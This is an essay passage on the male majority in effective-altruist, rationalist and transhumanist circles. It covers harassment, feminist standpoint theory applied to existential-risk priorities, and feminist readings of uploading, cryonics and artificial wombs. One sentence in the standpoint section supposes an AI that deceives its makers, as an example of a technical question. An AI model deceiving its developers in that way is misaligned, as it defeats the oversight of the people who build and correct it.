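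To find out why, one of the regular attendees ran two focus groups in the summer of 2018, one with four men and one with three women, including herself. She chose the men and women who had attended most often, excluding paid staff, and asked both groups the same questions. Their answers were very similar. Both groups came for the ideas, the company and help with their careers, and both sometimes felt ill-informed or not clever enough. Both also complained about lack of time, though the women stressed it more.

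The women mentioned problems that the men did not. They were feminists, and had met members who thought feminism was ridiculous or expected them to prove that women were disadvantaged at all. They also recalled clumsy advances, repeated messages and an occasion when the men in the room seemed oblivious to harassment. But they didn't consider effective altruism worse than other settings, and said that these experiences had little influence on whether they attended.

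The study covered only the most frequent attendees, so it would have missed any woman whom harassment had driven off after two events. The organiser recommended interviewing women who had stopped coming. Commenters also argued about whether men were simply more interested. The organiser answered that interest in the ideas couldn't explain why women came to lectures but stayed away from socials, even a marathon of Disney princess films. Another commenter objected, on similar grounds, that a group of enthusiasts can't be used to judge how interested other people are.

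*On inclusivity in Less Wrong* discusses a blogger who stayed away from LessWrong because its dispassionate debates on certain subjects felt threatening. It is unknown how many women leave for such reasons. The Scientific American commentary *A Different Take on Sexism in Science* argues that there is no clear evidence that harassment is the cause of the male majority in science and technology.

Alexander suspects that the shortage of women causes harassment more than harassment causes the shortage. If each man is equally likely to harass someone, a woman in a group with ten men for every woman will face ten times as much harassment as she would in an evenly split group. His arithmetic is right on that assumption, but it doesn't rule out harassment as a cause of the shortage. Women who are harassed more have more reason to leave, and each departure makes the ratio worse for those who remain.

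Successive rounds of the EA Survey gave no consistent sign that women left faster than men, which seems to conflict with the London records. Someone who went to one talk in London and never returned would probably not fill in a survey of people involved in effective altruism, so women may drop out mostly in the first few months, before they would appear in survey data.

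## The argument that who imagines the future shapes what is imagined

Critics argue that the male majority also shapes these communities' ideas about the future. Their reasoning comes largely from feminist philosophers of science, who developed it in the 1980s and 1990s for other subjects. It gives good reasons to expect a narrow group to miss some questions and favour unusual values. It gives weaker reasons to think the group is wrong about technical matters, such as how an advanced AI would behave, and it can't establish that gender makes the group narrow.

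### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's social position affects what they notice and what they value.
2. People who share a position tend to share blind spots.
3. The group's own discussions do not correct those blind spots.
4. The group's pictures of the future and its rankings of risks are therefore skewed.

Social position covers gender, class, race, nationality and occupation, along with the duties and treatment that come with them. A woman who has nursed a parent through dementia might ask who will look after people in a society where everyone lives to 150. A clever 25-year-old programmer might never think of it, and a group made up only of such programmers could discuss that society at length without anyone raising the question.

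Adding more people of the same kind doesn't help much either. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of a disaster, and half the variance in each person's error comes from an assumption they all share. Averaging the estimates cancels most of the individual errors but not the shared one. If the errors of n people have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) people whose errors are unrelated. Here ρ is 0.5, so the average of all 100 estimates is about as accurate as the average from two people with unrelated errors (100 / 50.5 ≈ 2).

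A "skewed" view of the future may rest on false beliefs or reflect unrepresentative priorities. A town council that spends its whole budget on golf courses may hold no false beliefs, but its priorities are not the town's. Critics accuse the futurist communities of both faults, and an objection that answers one accusation may not answer the other.

### Three theories of position and knowledge

In *Situated Knowledges*, the historian of science Donna Haraway (1988) took a position between two views of science. Some sociologists treated every scientific claim as a move in a struggle for power, which left feminists unable to offer a better account of the world. Traditional defenders of objectivity wrote as if scientists could see everything without having a particular viewpoint, an illusion she called the "god trick".

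Her alternative used eyesight as a metaphor. A dog, an insect and a spy satellite each register different things, depending on how their eyes or instruments work. People can be objective in a similarly limited way, by recognising where they are looking from and taking responsibility for what they claim to see. Haraway thought people with little power often have the better view, because they are more likely to see through the god trick, but she warned against romanticising them. She argued that being a woman doesn't make anyone a good observer, and that there is no single feminist standpoint.

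Haraway wrote that "immortality and omnipotence are not our goals", and she hoped for a world of "finite freedom" and "limited happiness". Though she was not writing about transhumanists, she disagrees with them about what to want, but that doesn't show that their predictions are wrong.

Standpoint theory grew out of Hegel's and Marx's idea that slaves and workers can understand a society in ways that masters and owners cannot. Feminists adapted it in the 1970s. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), the philosopher Alison Wylie calls its central idea the inversion thesis, which holds that people at the margins of a society may know some things better than the privileged do because of what they typically experience.

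In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), Sandra Harding turned this idea into advice for researchers. Ordinary scientific checks can expose one person's bias, because colleagues who don't share it may notice, but they can't reliably expose an assumption that almost everyone in a field shares. Harding therefore recommends starting research from the lives of marginalised people. Her example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who observed that women do most of the work of caring for bodies and homes. This frees some men to spend their days on abstract ideas, and the better the women do the work, the less those men notice it. Starting from the women's lives leads a researcher to ask why society divides work this way and how the economy depends on it. Men can start there too, and the answers may lie outside those lives, for instance in the decisions of policymakers. Harding considers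 such a starting point necessary for the greatest objectivity, but not sufficient.

The philosopher Helen Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, starts from the gap between data and theories. People need background assumptions to decide what an observation is evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives an example from the sixteenth century, when astronomers could not detect the shift in the stars' positions that a moving Earth should produce. Those who believed the Earth stood still took the missing shift as proof, while their opponents concluded that the stars were extremely far away.

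Longino argues that criticism from people with different assumptions keeps such choices from being merely personal. She sets four conditions that a community must meet for its agreement to deserve to count as knowledge. It must have public places for criticism, and its members must change their beliefs in response. They must also share standards for judging ideas and have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement doesn't come from power or from excluding dissenters. Equal authority brings a duty to include all relevant perspectives, but it doesn't make everyone an equal expert on every subject. Lee and Schunn explain that this approach treats communities and their procedures as more or less objective.

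The three theories recommend different remedies for, say, an institute staffed mostly by men that ranks threats to humanity. Following Haraway, its researchers would acknowledge that their view comes from a particular social position and answer for what they leave out. Following Harding, they would begin with the problems of people far from power, perhaps home-care workers or farmers in Bangladesh, before listing threats. Following Longino, they would bring in people who disagree with them, treat them as equals and revise the list when their criticism was good. None of these philosophers would think it enough to hire women who already agreed with everyone else.

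### From theory to existential risk

The fullest application of this argument to existential risk came from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider the field's original and most influential way of thinking. Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at the time, and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge.

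They describe the approach as a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the largest sum of well-being, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

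These values affect what counts as a risk. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", a state in which people control nature and produce wealth about as well as physically possible. Cremer and Kemp point out that under this definition, if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe, as extinction in a nuclear war would be. No observation could settle whether to call it one, because the answer depends on what one wants from the future.

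Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share these values. One survey found that even among philosophers, only 23.6% accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite the survey in which 90% of organised transhumanists were men, but they don't mention gender anywhere else in their discussion of representation, and say more about wealthy donors and elite universities.

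A later version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) recommends that researchers declare their assumptions, learn from older fields of risk assessment, diversify their approaches and make their judgements more democratic. It also recommends separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the study of which futures are good. Much of this resembles Longino's remedy, but the democratic part goes further, because a small group of experts who correctly identified the best future for humanity might still have no right to choose it for everyone.

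Gebru and Torres argue more from the history of the ideas than from the daily lives of the people who hold them. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application by standard methods, but nobody can properly test an "artificial general intelligence" whose uses are undefined. They then ask why so many organisations treat building one as an obvious goal, and trace the values behind it to Anglo-American eugenics. If people hand down such values through books, institutions and funding, a group with equal numbers of men and women could inherit them too. The remedy would be to build systems for specific tasks instead, whoever builds them.

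### Whether an idea's origin matters

One objection is that this argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who helped found modern statistics, were eugenicists, but the correlation coefficient still works. Cremer and Kemp accept the general point, writing that how representative a view is "says nothing" about whether it is right.

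The origin of a claim can still affect how far to trust it if the claim is hard to check. A broken thermometer may happen to show the correct temperature, but people who know it is broken have no reason to believe the reading. Origin matters less when people can check the claim independently, as they can with a second thermometer or by working through each step of a mathematical proof.

Estimates of existential risk depend much more on judgement. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six and considers AI the largest contributor. Cremer and Kemp say his figure for AI relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers, and they doubt the survey can show whether AI is an existential risk at all. Readers can reasonably ask who answered it and who interpreted the answers. But distrusting the estimate is no reason to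 replace it with a lower one, since the experts' blind spots could have led them to underestimate the danger.

The objection is more damaging to the historical part of Gebru and Torres's case than to their point about testing, which doesn't depend on history. Besides showing that eugenicists once held similar hopes, Gebru and Torres need evidence that the old prejudices influence decisions today, as DAIR says they do.

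The objection also doesn't apply to the complaint that a small group is imposing unusual values on everyone else, because that complaint isn't a claim that the group's beliefs are false.

### Whether women share a point of view

A critic who applies the argument to gender has to assume that men and women differ, on average, in what they notice or value. Some early standpoint theorists traced this difference to childhood. They thought boys form their identity by separating from their mothers and so become detached and abstract in their thinking, while girls identify with their mothers and become more attentive to relationships.

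Other feminists rejected such theories as essentialist, meaning that they assumed all women share one fixed nature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that oppression takes different forms for women of different races and sexual orientations. María Lugones and Elizabeth Spelman suspected that the supposed viewpoint of all women was that of fairly privileged white women. By 2003 Wylie saw a consensus among feminist philosophers of knowledge that social groups have no fixed nature and that no standpoint is automatically superior.

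Defenders can argue more modestly that women are more likely than men to experience pregnancy, unpaid care work or sexual harassment, and that such experiences may draw their attention to different questions. This is much more plausible but less useful to critics of a male majority. If experience is what matters, a childless woman with a computer science degree from Stanford may differ little from her male classmates, and a father who looks after a disabled child full-time might do more than she would to change an institute's agenda.

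Standpoint theorists also limit the claimed advantage, usually to contested political questions connected with a group's subordination. Women may well understand better than men how abusers will use AI to fake sexual images, but it is harder to see why they would be better at judging whether a training method will produce an AI that deceives its makers.

Values can influence research without making anyone's findings false. According to the encyclopedia, conservatives who study poverty among women tend to look at divorce, while feminists look at women's exclusion from better-paid jobs, and both may find real causes. Values also affect how much evidence people require before they act. Medical researchers sometimes stop a trial early when the results are dramatic and waiting would harm patients. Similarly, people who would lose their jobs if governments halted AI research may want stronger evidence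 of danger than people who would lose nothing.

Some women who lead work on catastrophic risk seem not to have found the field's priorities alien, which counts against the claim that who imagines the future shapes what is imagined. Cari Tuna co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders. Beth Barnes founded METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts, which surveys researchers about the risks of AI.

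A critic could reply, as Haraway has argued, that people from subordinate groups sometimes adopt the dominant group's outlook. But if women's dissent counts as insight and their agreement as conformity, nothing women say could count against the theory. Longino made the related argument that standpoint theorists have no non-circular way to decide whose standpoint deserves special trust.

A better reply is that a few female leaders are weak evidence about women in general, because people who find the arguments for AI risk weak seldom make a career in the field. But this selection also weakens the critic's claim that men shaped the field's ideas. If fewer women than men find those arguments convincing, the ideas themselves may be why the field is mostly male.

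### Class, discipline and money

Even if members of these communities share blind spots, gender may not be the cause. Cremer and Kemp point out that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that very rich people pay for much of it. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on risks from AI, about twice the $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The judgement of one married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and their advisers may explain that ratio better than the gender of the researchers who received the money.

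Academic philosophy is also mostly male, yet fewer than a quarter of the philosophers in the survey were consequentialists. Judging by this rough comparison, a male majority is not enough to produce the moral outlook that Cremer and Kemp describe.

Nationality may be a bigger gap than gender. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that asked 272 experts to rank the risks of AI. Among those who gave a gender, 26.4% were women, about half their share of the world's population. Among the 211 who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population, about 20 times its share of the panel. If social position shapes ideas about risk, this imbalance is at least as worrying as the shortage of women.

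A defender of the content claim can answer that these causes work together. Rich donors to the field mostly made their money in a male-dominated industry, and men and women may experience the same elite university differently. This answer is plausible, but it turns the claim into one about wealthy, Western, technically trained men. Critics who blame gender in particular need comparisons in which gender varies and the other factors stay the same.

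### Whether debate corrects the blind spots

Rationalists and effective altruists argue constantly, often about their own assumptions. LessWrong and the EA Forum provide public places for criticism, and expected-value reasoning provides a shared standard, so the communities seem to meet two of Longino's four conditions. It is less clear whether members change their beliefs in response to outsiders or treat them as equals. Researchers have described a heavy reliance on trust and reputation in AI safety, which makes equal treatment harder because newcomers have neither.

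Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that alternatives get little attention. By May 2021, other writers had cited Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk a combined 1,046 times, while a 2018 paper that proposed a different framework had 24 citations. They call the comparison imperfect, and one reason is that Bostrom's papers were much older. Even so, each had received roughly five times as many citations per year as the 2018 paper. Some of the citations surely came from critics, however, so the counts don't measure agreement.

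They also noticed that existential-risk researchers were willing to ban dangerous biological experiments but reluctant to stop or delay AI. They suggest that one reason may be that the researchers want AI, because it is central to the techno-utopian future and engineered viruses are not. Yet Yudkowsky, who came out of the transhumanist movement, now wants AI research to stop. So people in a mostly male community can reach conclusions that conflict with their hopes. But members already debated the danger of AI, and Harding was worried about assumptions so widely shared that nobody debates them.

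Longino's ideal may also suit pure science better than the ranking of risks. She accepts several partial theories at once, each useful for different purposes, but a funder with one budget has to choose one ranking, even after hearing every critic. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, found her positive account fruitful but her pluralism unclear.

### What evidence would count

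| Step in the argument | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Position affects what people notice and value | Men and women with the same training and information worry about different risks | The differences disappear once training and information are equal |
| People who share a position share blind spots | Mixed groups raise questions that all-male groups miss when given the same task | Groups of similar class and training produce the same lists, whatever their gender mix |
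| Discussion doesn't correct the blind spots | Members acknowledge good outside criticism but keep the same definitions and budgets | Definitions and budgets change after outside criticism |
| The resulting agenda is skewed | Priorities shift when more women join, even though funding stays the same | Priorities follow money or new AI systems while membership stays the same |

The 2026 expert study could show whether men and women in the field worry about different risks, because its organisers recorded gender and asked everyone to judge the same list. With 184 men and 71 women, a comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but could easily miss a smaller one. It would not cover women outside the field.

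A better experiment would recruit men and women who had never encountered the arguments for AI risk, give them the same material and ask them to rank the dangers before and after reading it. If the men's and women's rankings already differed before the reading, the material could not have caused that difference. If they diverged only afterwards, the men and women must have judged the same arguments differently. Researchers could then randomly assign the participants to all-male, all-female and mixed groups, and record which questions each group discussed and which changed minds.

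## Feminist readings of transhumanist writing, images and projects

Feminist scholars who study transhumanist books, talks and films often find in them the story of a man who leaves his body behind and starts life again in a machine, without a mother. Some science-fiction films tell this story almost openly. The story fits less well with the best-known transhumanist account of uploading (transferring a mind to a computer), and women have also written versions of it.

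### How to test a reading

A reading is a claim about how the details of a work fit together. The most useful details for supporting it are those that the reading explains and the plot doesn't require. Suppose a critic says that a film about a frozen policeman is really about birth. If the policeman thaws out naked, wet and curled up like a foetus, that supports the reading, because the plot could have had him thaw in a chair. A room full of refrigeration equipment doesn't, because any film about freezing people would need one.

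A reading is weak if it has to leave out prominent details, if a rival reading explains more of them, or if no detail could have counted against it.

In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), Hayles gives an example of how critics can check a reading against the original text. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a player exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. In a second version, the player tries to tell a human from a machine. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges called the first version a red herring, arguing that a man who passes for a woman in writing proves nothing about gender. Hayles replies that Turing describes the two games in parallel, without contrasting them, as if they proved the same sort of thing.

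Readers can check these interpretations against Turing's paper, which also suggests a third. Turing asks whether the questioner would be wrong as often with a machine in the game as with a man and a woman, so the first game may only set the error rate that the machine has to match. Hayles also suggests that Hodges misread the passage to protect the idea that a person's body determines their gender. Nothing Turing wrote could confirm that claim, because it is about Hodges's motives.

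Critics also choose which works to discuss. A critic who picks five films because each contains a rebirth can explain how rebirth scenes work, but not how common they are. Estimating that would take a random sample of films and at least two people marking the scenes separately, with their agreement compared to what chance would produce. Literary and cultural critics seldom work this way, because they mostly want to understand images rather than count them.

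### Hoyle's thesis

The most detailed recent study is Hoyle's Lancaster University doctoral thesis, *Imagining Techno-Transcendence* (2024). It argues that transhumanists rebuild ideas about masculinity, whiteness and able bodies whenever they picture the future.

Hoyle originally planned to attend transhumanist conferences in the United States, record the gender, race and age of the people there, and study how posters, lanyards and university venues made the events look like academic conferences. The speakers and organisers would have known that a researcher was present, but most of the audience would not. The pandemic ended the fieldwork, so the thesis relies instead on talks, popular books, a magazine profile, a novel, films and television series.

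This change matters because a researcher at a conference can observe things that nobody planned to publish, such as who interrupts whom or which questions make the room laugh. Hoyle had doubts about interviews even before the pandemic, since prominent people are practised at presenting themselves well. But a published talk is prepared at least as carefully, and a researcher working from one can't ask follow-up questions.

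Hoyle's thesis treats transhumanism as a set of imaginaries, meaning shared pictures of the future that people sustain through what they write, show and do. When a company freezes a dead customer's head, it makes revival look like a service that somebody will one day deliver. Hoyle rejects the usual description of transhumanism as a social movement because its leading figures are often rich and don't seek to change the social order. That account of their politics is debatable, since Hughes and other transhumanists have campaigned for a more democratic transhumanism.

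Hoyle also refuses to treat transhumanists as a demographic. The word suggests a population with clear borders that a researcher can isolate and study, and it can make gender and race look like fixed properties of bodies. It is also a poor fit for people who hope to leave their bodies. In Hoyle's view, it leads to "unproductive questions", such as why some women share these hopes.

This caution is reasonable, because a headcount can't explain how a talk or a film makes some people seem to belong in the future and others not. But the thesis still depends on a claim about numbers, because it repeatedly says that most of the people who hold these imaginaries are white men and that this is fundamental to what they imagine. If so, the women who share these imaginaries are the most informative cases available, since they could show whether the same hopes take a different form when a woman holds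 them.

### The futurist as hero

The thesis centers on the technological futurist, a man whom audiences trust to report on a future nobody has seen. Hoyle traces him back to the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle, who demonstrated his air pump to gentlemen whose word counted as proof. Haraway called such an observer the "modest witness", a man who seemed to add nothing of his own to what he saw. Women could not be modest witnesses because they lacked the independent standing that made a gentleman's word count.

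One of Hoyle's main examples is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts that humans will merge with intelligent machines by 2045. In *Immortality, Inc.* (2020), the journalist Chip Walter writes that Kurzweil was a gifted boy whose hero was Tom Swift, the young inventor in a series of children's books. At 17, Kurzweil demonstrated a music-composing machine on national television. Walter attributes Kurzweil's friendships with several other men who hope to defeat ageing to a shared interest in science. Hoyle thinks their shared masculinity, race and class also matter, and that Walter never considers this.

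The second source on Kurzweil is a 2005 TED talk with more than three million views. In it, he showed a series of rising graphs and announced that by 2010 computers would disappear into people's clothes and write images directly onto their retinas. Hoyle argues in the thesis that such failed predictions don't end a futurist's authority, because that authority comes from the stage, the graphs and the kind of man who is speaking.

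Hoyle shows convincingly that Walter's book reads like a hero's story. But this kind of hero may not be peculiar to transhumanism or to men, since biographers of Marie Curie also start with a brilliant child. Viewing figures can't show whether people believed the talk. Some of Kurzweil's authority may come from correct predictions, such as his prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, which happened in 1997.

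Hoyle's account of Bostrom relies mainly on a 2015 *New Yorker* profile by Raffi Khatchadourian. It describes a philosopher who avoids handshakes, drinks a daily "elixir" of fruit, vegetables, protein and fat, and wears an ankle bracelet engraved with the contact details of Alcor, a company that freezes the dead. Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom tends to see the mind as perfect code and the body as inefficient hardware. Hoyle connects these details to a wider wish to control the body and keep it free of contamination.

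They would fit a man who worries about germs just as well. The comparison with hardware is also Khatchadourian's, so it is better evidence of how a magazine portrays Bostrom than of what he thinks. The thesis overstates his position when it says the transhumanist route to safety "always ends" with people uploading their minds. Hoyle reports elsewhere that Bostrom's answer to dangerous AI is to build machines with the right values, which people could do without giving up their bodies.

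Hoyle's discussion of pronouns shows how hard it can be to say what would count against a reading. In an essay on why he wants to be posthuman, Bostrom imagines a former hairdresser who might become a shopkeeper or a golfer, and calls this person "she". Hoyle argues that the word lets men imagine themselves as someone else. But the thesis also cites the linguist Dale Spender's argument that "he" leads readers to think of men. If both "he" and "she" make a text masculine, pronouns are no evidence either way. A more ordinary explanation for Bostrom's choice is that many philosophers write "she" to avoid treating men as the standard case.

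### Moravec's operation

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote the classic description of uploading in his book *Mind Children* (1988). His reasoning depends on what a brain does rather than what it is made of. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) estimates the brain's power from the retina, which sends it about a million signals ten times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out each signal, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. He multiplies this by 10,000 to account for the rest of the brain and gets 10 trillion instructions a second. The calculation assumes that a machine with the same outputs as the retina does the same job.

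Moravec expected robots to overtake people within decades. He found it depressing to think of long-lived humans listening while their "artificial progeny" explained new discoveries in baby talk. Redesigning human genes would not be enough to keep up, since protein survives only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and neurons are slow. *Mind Children* therefore proposes an operation:

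1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake. A computer stands ready beside the table.
2. The surgeon's hand, which bristles with tiny instruments, scans the top layer of the brain. The surgeon writes a program that imitates that layer.
3. The patient presses a button to switch from the living layer to the program and back, and checks that they feel the same.
4. The surgeon leaves the program in charge, sucks away the layer of brain and starts on the next one.
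5. When the skull is empty, the surgeon takes its hand out. The body convulses and dies.
6. After a moment of silence and darkness, the patient wakes in a new artificial body, having chosen its style, colour and material.

*Everybody has No Body* (2009), a blog post on Hayles's book, explains two theories of personal identity. According to the body-identity theory, a person survives only if the material of their body continues. Moravec prefers the pattern-identity theory, according to which a person is a pattern of activity and can survive in any material that keeps the pattern going. The operation makes this theory persuasive by taking small steps, because if losing the first layer doesn't kill the patient, it is hard to say which later layer would.

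However, the button can't show that nothing has been lost. The program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the living layer would have sent, so the patient would report no difference either way. The story shows what the pattern-identity theory implies, but it can't show that the theory is true.

Hayles found the operation nightmarish. She thinks Moravec's mistake comes from a theory of information that the engineer Claude Shannon published in the 1940s. Shannon measured the information in a message by how improbable the message was. If the possible messages have probabilities p, the average information is −Σ p log₂ p, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit whether it arrives by telegraph or by letter. The formula leaves out the material that carries the message because engineers didn't need it. In a later essay, Metanexus' *H-*, Hayles objects that people stretched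 this definition far beyond its purpose, until it seemed that a mind could move between bodies as a message moves between wires.

She herself believes that the form of a person's body shapes how they think. Someone whose heart pounds before a speech, for example, may judge the audience differently because of it. A defender of uploading can reply that the computer should imitate the heart and hormones as well. The dispute is then about whether a complete imitation of a living person would be that person, and studying Moravec's imagery cannot settle that.

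This objection doesn't depend on gender either, since it applies equally to a woman's mind. Moravec calls the patient "you" throughout and never mentions the patient's sex. Hayles, not Moravec, compares the removal of the brain to liposuction, an operation that many people associate with women. Hoyle gives a historical reason for gender to matter, arguing that white men find it easiest to imagine themselves without bodies because Western culture has long treated their bodies as the norm, which needs no mention. That may well explain why the idea appeals to more men than women, but showing this would take evidence about readers.

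### Birth without mothers

Hoyle goes further than Hayles and argues that uploading is really a wish to give birth to oneself, rather than to do without a body. The phrase "self-birthing of man" comes from Haraway, who noticed a similar story in advertisements for laboratory equipment. One showed a middle-aged scientist in slippers and a lab coat cradling a baby monkey in a nappy, with no woman present.

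Films and television provide the clearest examples. In the series *Altered Carbon* (2018), the hero floats naked in dark fluid, connected by a tube to life-support machinery. Workers then unzip the bag around him and slime pours out. The series' own term for the tube is "umbilicus", which makes the birth imagery explicit. In *Demolition Man* (1993), a policeman lies curled up and naked while the fluid around him freezes. Decades later, a laser cuts him out of the ice, still curled up.

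The evidence from the comedy series *Upload* (2020) is thinner. A programmer dying after a car crash sits under a metal cylinder, where a beam of light destroys his head. He wakes in a digital resort to a woman's voice. Hoyle sees the cylinder as a womb and the scene as an escape from the women around him, especially the girlfriend who pressed him into uploading. But the scene also includes a contract to sign, a promise of virtual sex and a worker who says how plush the resort is. These details don't fit the womb reading, but can all be explained as satire of technology companies and their customers.

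These examples also come from screenwriters, who need not be transhumanists. Hoyle accepts this and argues that transhumanist imaginaries spread into the wider culture. The influence could equally run from films to transhumanists. And if stories of motherless rebirth are common in popular entertainment, they can't owe much to the gender composition of a few futurist communities.

Cryonics is the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Alcor keeps more than 200 bodies in Arizona at −196 °C, and charges at least $220,000 for a whole body or $80,000 for a head. Hoyle interprets the freezer as another substitute womb, from which the customer hopes to emerge remade.

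The anthropologist Tiffany Romain spent time among American cryonicists and recorded what they hoped for. According to her 2010 account, which Hoyle quotes, some wanted to live inside a computer or send out robot bodies by remote control. Others wanted to wake up aged 18, or with a full head of hair and no need for glasses, and some wanted to try changing gender. Many hoped to keep their bodies and improve them. Romain also found that women were less than a quarter of Alcor's members, and that most of them had followed a husband, partner, father or son. Her study therefore supports the claim that cryonicists are mostly men more strongly than the idea that they are trying to give birth to themselves.

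Moravec's writing fits the birth reading only in part. He describes robots as humanity's children, in his book's title and elsewhere, and these children have no mothers. But in his article he titles the section on uploading "Transmigration", the old word for a soul's passage into another body. Birth produces a new person with no memories, whereas the operation is meant to preserve someone who already exists, which is why the patient stays awake almost throughout.

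In *The Religion of Technology*, the historian David Noble argued that Western inventors took over a medieval Christian hope that useful arts could help restore the perfection Adam had before the Fall. He thought this hope was male from the start, since monks who had excluded women from their lives imagined an Eden before Eve. Hoyle recounts that Noble found the nickname "Adam" attached to the first crewed spaceflight, early artificial-life programs and the composite human genome. In an earlier book, Noble described fertility treatment as a step towards "a womb for men".

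The names are good evidence that scientists take nicknames from the Bible, but weaker evidence of a wish to do without women. Adam is an obvious name for the first of anything human, and geneticists also speak of "mitochondrial Eve", the most recent woman from whom everyone alive descends through mothers alone.

In the 1990s the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich studied artificial-life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, who wrote programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for space in a computer's memory. *Silicon Second Nature* (1998) describes how some of them spoke of themselves as gods of the worlds they had made. Because the researchers used this language themselves, the idea of the programmer as creator has stronger support than the idea that a metal cylinder is a womb. Hoyle uses another of Helmreich's points, that pictures on a screen help make digital creatures seem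 alive, much as scans encourage people to think of a foetus as separate from the woman carrying it.

The feminist scholar Sarah Kember also observed that artificial-life researchers take over the godlike act of creating life and then credit the computer. It is unclear how much of this is masculine. A woman who wrote a self-copying program would also have made something lifelike without a mother, and she might enjoy feeling like a god just as much.

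### Whether technology will dissolve gender

Some transhumanists reply to critics that technology will free people from gender altogether. "Postgenderism", a 2008 paper by the futurist George Dvorsky and James Hughes, gives the fullest statement of this view. They expect artificial wombs to make pregnancy unnecessary and new fertility techniques to let people of any sex have children together. Masculine and feminine traits would remain, but everyone could choose among them. On this view, birth without mothers is good for women, because pregnancy and childcare are much of what holds them back.

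In *Posthuman Gender*, Abbott (2013) sympathises with Dvorsky and Hughes's goal of a gender-neutral society but disagrees with their argument for using technology to reach it. They write that attempts to build such societies have "reached the limits of biological gender", so that only technology can take them further. Abbott, who is also a transhumanist, answers that blaming biology for inequality makes the inequality look natural. In Abbott's view, bodies get their meaning from society, and that meaning can change without surgery. Abbott also distrusts optimistic accounts in which gender becomes another thing to buy. A fashion model may become famous for looking androgynous while other people who look the same face violence in the street.

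Kyle Munkittrick, who defends transhumanism, argues in *On the Importance of Being a Cyborg Feminist* (2012) that transhumanists need feminist theory. Munkittrick points out that transhumanists and feminists usually agree about abortion, contraception and sex education, but that technology doesn't remove social norms by itself. Medical treatment for transgender people improves every year, for example, yet someone with a male birth certificate and a female driving licence may still not know whom the law allows them to marry. Munkittrick also complains that Bostrom's history of the movement quotes Haraway's line that she would rather be a cyborg than a goddess, but doesn't discuss her ideas.

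Other feminist philosophers judge each technology separately. Veit and Browning, in *Feminism and Enhancement*, accept that people might choose to enhance traits coded as male, such as cool rationality, and neglect empathy and care. They therefore define an enhancement as something that improves a person's life by that person's own standards. Their main example is endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Doctors often take years to diagnose it, partly because they discount women's pain. It runs in families, and gene editing might one day prevent it. Veit and Browning would give women priority in weighing the risks, and would never oblige anyone to use the technique.

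This example shows that a wish to improve the body need not be masculinist. It is weak evidence about the transhumanist movement, because the two philosophers describe what enhancement could be for rather than what transhumanists spend their time on.

Postgenderism and the feminist readings can both be right. People may sincerely hope for a future without gender and still picture its typical inhabitant as a man, just as an employer may want more female engineers and still say "he" when describing one. Hoyle has a fair point against anyone who thinks this hope is enough to answer the feminist criticism. But masculine imagery in a film or a talk doesn't show that the hope is insincere.

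### The same images in works by women

Martine Rothblatt's writing contains nearly everything Hoyle finds in the men's. In a 2013 essay, "Mind Is Deeper Than Matter", she imagines growing an adult-sized body outside a womb in 20 months and writing a stored copy of someone's mind into its empty brain. This is much closer to birth without a mother than Moravec's operation is. She also looks forward to escaping the flesh, which she compares to a prison.

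Other parts of Rothblatt's work fit the pattern less well. She imagines digital children who combine the minds of two parents, so reproduction in her future still involves a couple. She commissioned a robot, Bina48, in the likeness of her wife. She argues from her experience as a transgender woman that a person's identity lies in the mind and that nobody should have to accept the role their body suggests. Hoyle rejects the conspiracy theory that transgender rights are a step towards transhumanism, but criticises Rothblatt for comparing the division of the sexes to apartheid and for treating race as something people will soon be able to choose.

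The designer Natasha Vita-More, who co-edited *The Transhumanist Reader* with Max More, shares the men's impatience with bodies that wear out, but she wants to redesign the body rather than leave it. She designed a future body, *Primo Posthuman*, that doesn't age, has parts its owner can upgrade, and can change gender.

Feminist interest in artificial wombs also predates most of the transhumanist movement. In *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970), Shulamith Firestone argued that women would not be free until technology relieved them of pregnancy, so that children would be born to both sexes equally. Hoyle acknowledges how close this is to Rothblatt's position. Readers can't tell from an image of an artificial womb alone whether it stands for women's freedom from compulsory motherhood or men's wish to manage without women.

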